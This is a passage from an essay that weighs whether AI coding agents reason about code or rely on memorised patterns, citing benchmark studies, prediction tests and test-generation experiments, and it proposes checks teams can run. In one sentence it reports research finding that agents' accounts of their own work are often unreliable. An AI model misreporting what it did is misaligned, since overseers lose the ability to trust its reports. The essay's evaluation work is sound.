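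These figures show that agents with similar pass rates can work in very different ways, but not that Opus 4.6 reasons less than Opus 4.5. Four of the six parts of the score, with 65% of the weight, measure how closely a run resembles other successful runs, so an agent that finds a better route than the others loses points. Sahoo and colleagues class 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid alternative approaches.

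Another 19 were short runs in which the agent made a small change and didn't check it, which was especially common with Opus 4.6. Skipping the check is a bad habit, but an expert who sees the fault at once might do the same. In 42 others, the agent succeeded through repeated attempts. This looks most like trial and error, though an agent can also learn something from each failure. The remaining lucky passes were 41 partial fixes, which the researchers attribute to weak tests, and 5 runs with excessive exploration.

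The cutoff of 47 has no special connection with reasoning. The researchers chose it because it best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study that weighted similar measurements differently.

A high score doesn't prove that an agent reasoned. An agent that remembered the fix could still read the relevant files, make the edit and run the tests in a sensible order. Lucky passes deserve less trust only if they are wrong more often than other passes, and running stronger tests on both groups would show whether they are.

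There is better evidence that agents that work methodically are more likely to succeed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Agents that gathered information before editing and spent more of their effort on checking solved more tasks. The number of steps did not reliably predict success. Earlier studies had linked longer runs to failure, but when this study compared different agents on the same task, longer runs were linked to success.

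They also found 12 tasks that no agent solved, although each fix changed no more than ten lines in one file. In one task, the chart library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution for high-definition screens and then saved the doubled value. Each time someone saved and reloaded the figure, the value doubled again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The fix was three lines long, but finding it required connecting the code that handles screens with the code that saves figures. The best agents found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10.

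Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute these failures to gaps in reasoning about how a program's parts fit together and in knowledge of what the program is for. This fits Naur's argument. But a fix for one of these tasks also had to make about twice as many failing tests pass as a fix for a similar task that every agent solved. Some of the 12 tasks may have unfair tests, like those OpenAI's audit found.

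### Predicting what code will do

Researchers can also ask a model to predict a piece of code's output without running it. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) used small Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark. They asked models about the published inputs and about ten new inputs for each function, and separately renamed the variables.

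| Model | Published inputs | New inputs | Functions with all ten new inputs right | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 75.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 have the same score on the published benchmark, but only Gemini's carries over. This difference, which the usual score doesn't show, is the clearest support for the critics' third step. Gemini's results are also close to what the definition of reasoning requires, at least for small functions, which is evidence against any general claim that language models can't follow what code does.

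GPT-5.2's accuracy on the published inputs also fell to 76.2% when the researchers added instructions about data types and errors. Its score was between 75% and 80% whenever they changed the inputs, the variable names or the wording of the question. Memorising the published questions would produce this pattern, but the researchers' use of default settings could also explain it, because those settings may have limited how much GPT-5.2 worked through each problem before answering.

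Wording had an even larger effect on inputs that make a program stop with an error. The original instructions asked for an output and didn't mention errors, and GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in 14.8% of cases. When the instructions said that errors were possible and gave an example, its score rose to 80.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 48.6% to 98.2%. The low scores were therefore mostly due to the models taking the original question literally.

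Earlier models did well on unusual inputs too. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 427 programs with ordinary inputs, boundary cases and invalid inputs. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%. The models' written reasoning showed where they went wrong, for instance by making arithmetic errors, miscounting positions in a list or misjudging a built-in function. Giving the models a calculation tool corrected 58% of the computation errors. A coding agent can usually run the code, so such errors matter less in its work than in these tests.

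The second part of the definition, that answers should change when the code's behaviour changes, is harder to test fairly. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) made one-line changes that altered how programs behaved, then asked eight models to write passing tests for the new versions. In one program, which counted distinct words, they changed the loop to ignore the last word. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different words and an expected answer of 10, but the altered program returned 9.

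On average, 66.5% of the new tests passed. Of the 23,977 that failed, more than 99% would have passed on the original program, which the models hadn't seen. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on patterns from training. But a person might assume that a program which skips its last word has a bug, and write the same test. In ordinary work, teams often want such a test, like one that expects free delivery at exactly £50 and fails because the shop's code is faulty.

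Changes that didn't affect a program's behaviour, such as adding a redundant `else`, also lowered the average pass rate, to 79%. Part of this fall comes from how the programs were selected. The researchers kept only programs that had passed all of their first set of tests, so the starting rate was 100%, and a second attempt on the unaltered programs would probably have scored lower too. The difference between 79% and 66.5% is therefore a better guide to the effect of changing what a program does than the fall from 100%.

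### Replies to the critique

The most practical reply is that users need reliable results, regardless of how the agent produces them. The cost model supports this view, since it includes the chance that a change is correct but not whether the agent reasoned. If a team audits a random sample of an agent's changes and finds that 95% are correct, that estimate is equally good whether the agent reasoned or remembered the answers.

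This reply works as long as the team keeps giving the agent the same kind of task. In an invented example, an agent gets 95% of familiar tasks right and 70% of unfamiliar ones. If 60% of its tasks are familiar, it is right 85% of the time overall. The team then moves it to an old in-house system where only 10% of tasks are familiar, and its overall accuracy falls to 72.5%. Using the earlier figures for an ordinary feature, the value of a checked change drops from 50 minutes to 12.5, although the agent hasn't changed. Knowing how an agent succeeds therefore helps users judge when its past results will stop applying.

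A second reply is that models succeed on problems they can't have memorised. For example, GPT-5.4 mini solved 19 new tasks whose fixes nobody had published when OpenAI released the model. It may have seen similar fixes, but much of programming is applying known techniques to new cases. GPT-5.4 mini passed only 17.27% of the new tasks, compared with 46.8% of the older tasks in SWE-bench Verified, though the new tasks may be harder.

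People also write code they can't explain. They copy examples from websites and change inherited code by trial and error. The second compiler team Naur describes had good documentation but still didn't understand the design. Companies accept such work after testing and review, so it would be inconsistent to reject an agent's code only because the agent lacks a theory of the program.

That answers the claim that code without understanding is worthless, but it doesn't make unchecked code safe, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A person who designed a change can often explain it to a colleague a month later, while an agent starting a new session has to reconstruct the reasons from the code and any saved notes. Yang and colleagues also found that agents' accounts of their work are often unreliable.

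The last reply is that some experiments have found language models using general rules instead of surface patterns. This responds to the view that the models are "stochastic parrots", which can only recombine patterns in the text they have seen. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models without giving any examples. The rules called for sentences unlike those in ordinary text, so reproducing familiar patterns would often have led to wrong answers.

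For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some models produced translations that exactly matched a complex answer key. The paper claims only that some abstraction exists, not human-like understanding, and it agrees with the critics that plausible output doesn't reveal how a model produced it. The experiments concerned language, so they don't measure reasoning about code, though they make it more believable.

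### What each side establishes

The critics are right that a score on familiar tasks can overstate how well an agent will do elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues disguised the code, the scores of the four models they tested fell by 6 to 14 points. The models still kept most of their original scores, however, and the critics have not shown that agents only recall or guess.

The replies rule out recall as a complete explanation, but they don't show how well an agent will do on a team's own code. Because the evidence for reasoning is much stronger for some models than for others, a team can't rely on general claims about what language models can or can't do. It has to test the model it uses, and repeat the test when it changes models.

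Naur's concern is only partly resolved. All the experiments on memory and prediction use single tasks, but his argument was about people changing a program over years. The maintenance studies described earlier are fairly reassuring about how often people have to edit agents' code, but they don't show whether anyone still understands the whole system.

### Extra measurements for unchecked code

The most useful addition is a comparison between familiar and unfamiliar work. A team can separate the agent's results on public frameworks from those on in-house code, and its results on tasks written before the model's release from those on later tasks. The tasks compared should be similar in size and difficulty, or the difference may have nothing to do with memory. If the agent does much worse on in-house code, the team should use that lower figure when deciding which output to leave unread.

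A renaming test can show whether familiarity is the cause. The team copies a project, consistently replaces its names with other meaningful ones, confirms that the existing tests still pass, and runs the agent on both versions. Suppose the agent solves 80 of 100 tasks with the original names and 68 with the new ones. It solves 16 tasks only in the original version and 4 only in the renamed one. If renaming made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

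The team should also change what the code has to do. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) does this for questions about real projects. A model alters existing tests, and the researchers run the altered code to get the new correct answers, so remembering the original answer doesn't help. In the shop, the team could ask for free delivery on orders under £50, which reverses the usual rule. An agent that still writes the usual rule is repeating a familiar pattern instead of following the request.

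Asking for predictions takes little extra time. Before running its code, the agent states what the result should be for a few inputs that someone else chose, including boundary values. If the shop's agent says delivery on a £50 order should be free and its code returns £4, the mismatch exposes the error. If the agent has misread the request, it will predict £4 and its code will also return £4, so someone should also compare the predictions with the request.

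The team can test for the understanding that Naur described by asking for a follow-up change some weeks later. For example, they might ask an agent in a new session, with only the code and the saved notes, to add a lower free-delivery threshold for members. The team then checks whether the agent updates the refund code and every copy of the old threshold, and whether the earlier features still work. This takes longer than a prediction test, so it makes most sense for code that the team expects to keep.

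If runs that score low on the agent's steps turned out to be wrong more often, scores such as those from AgentLens could help a team choose which changes to check. If 30% of lucky passes and 15% of other passes were wrong, the team would need to check about 120 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone has made that comparison, teams have reason to check low-scoring changes but not to skip checking high-scoring ones.
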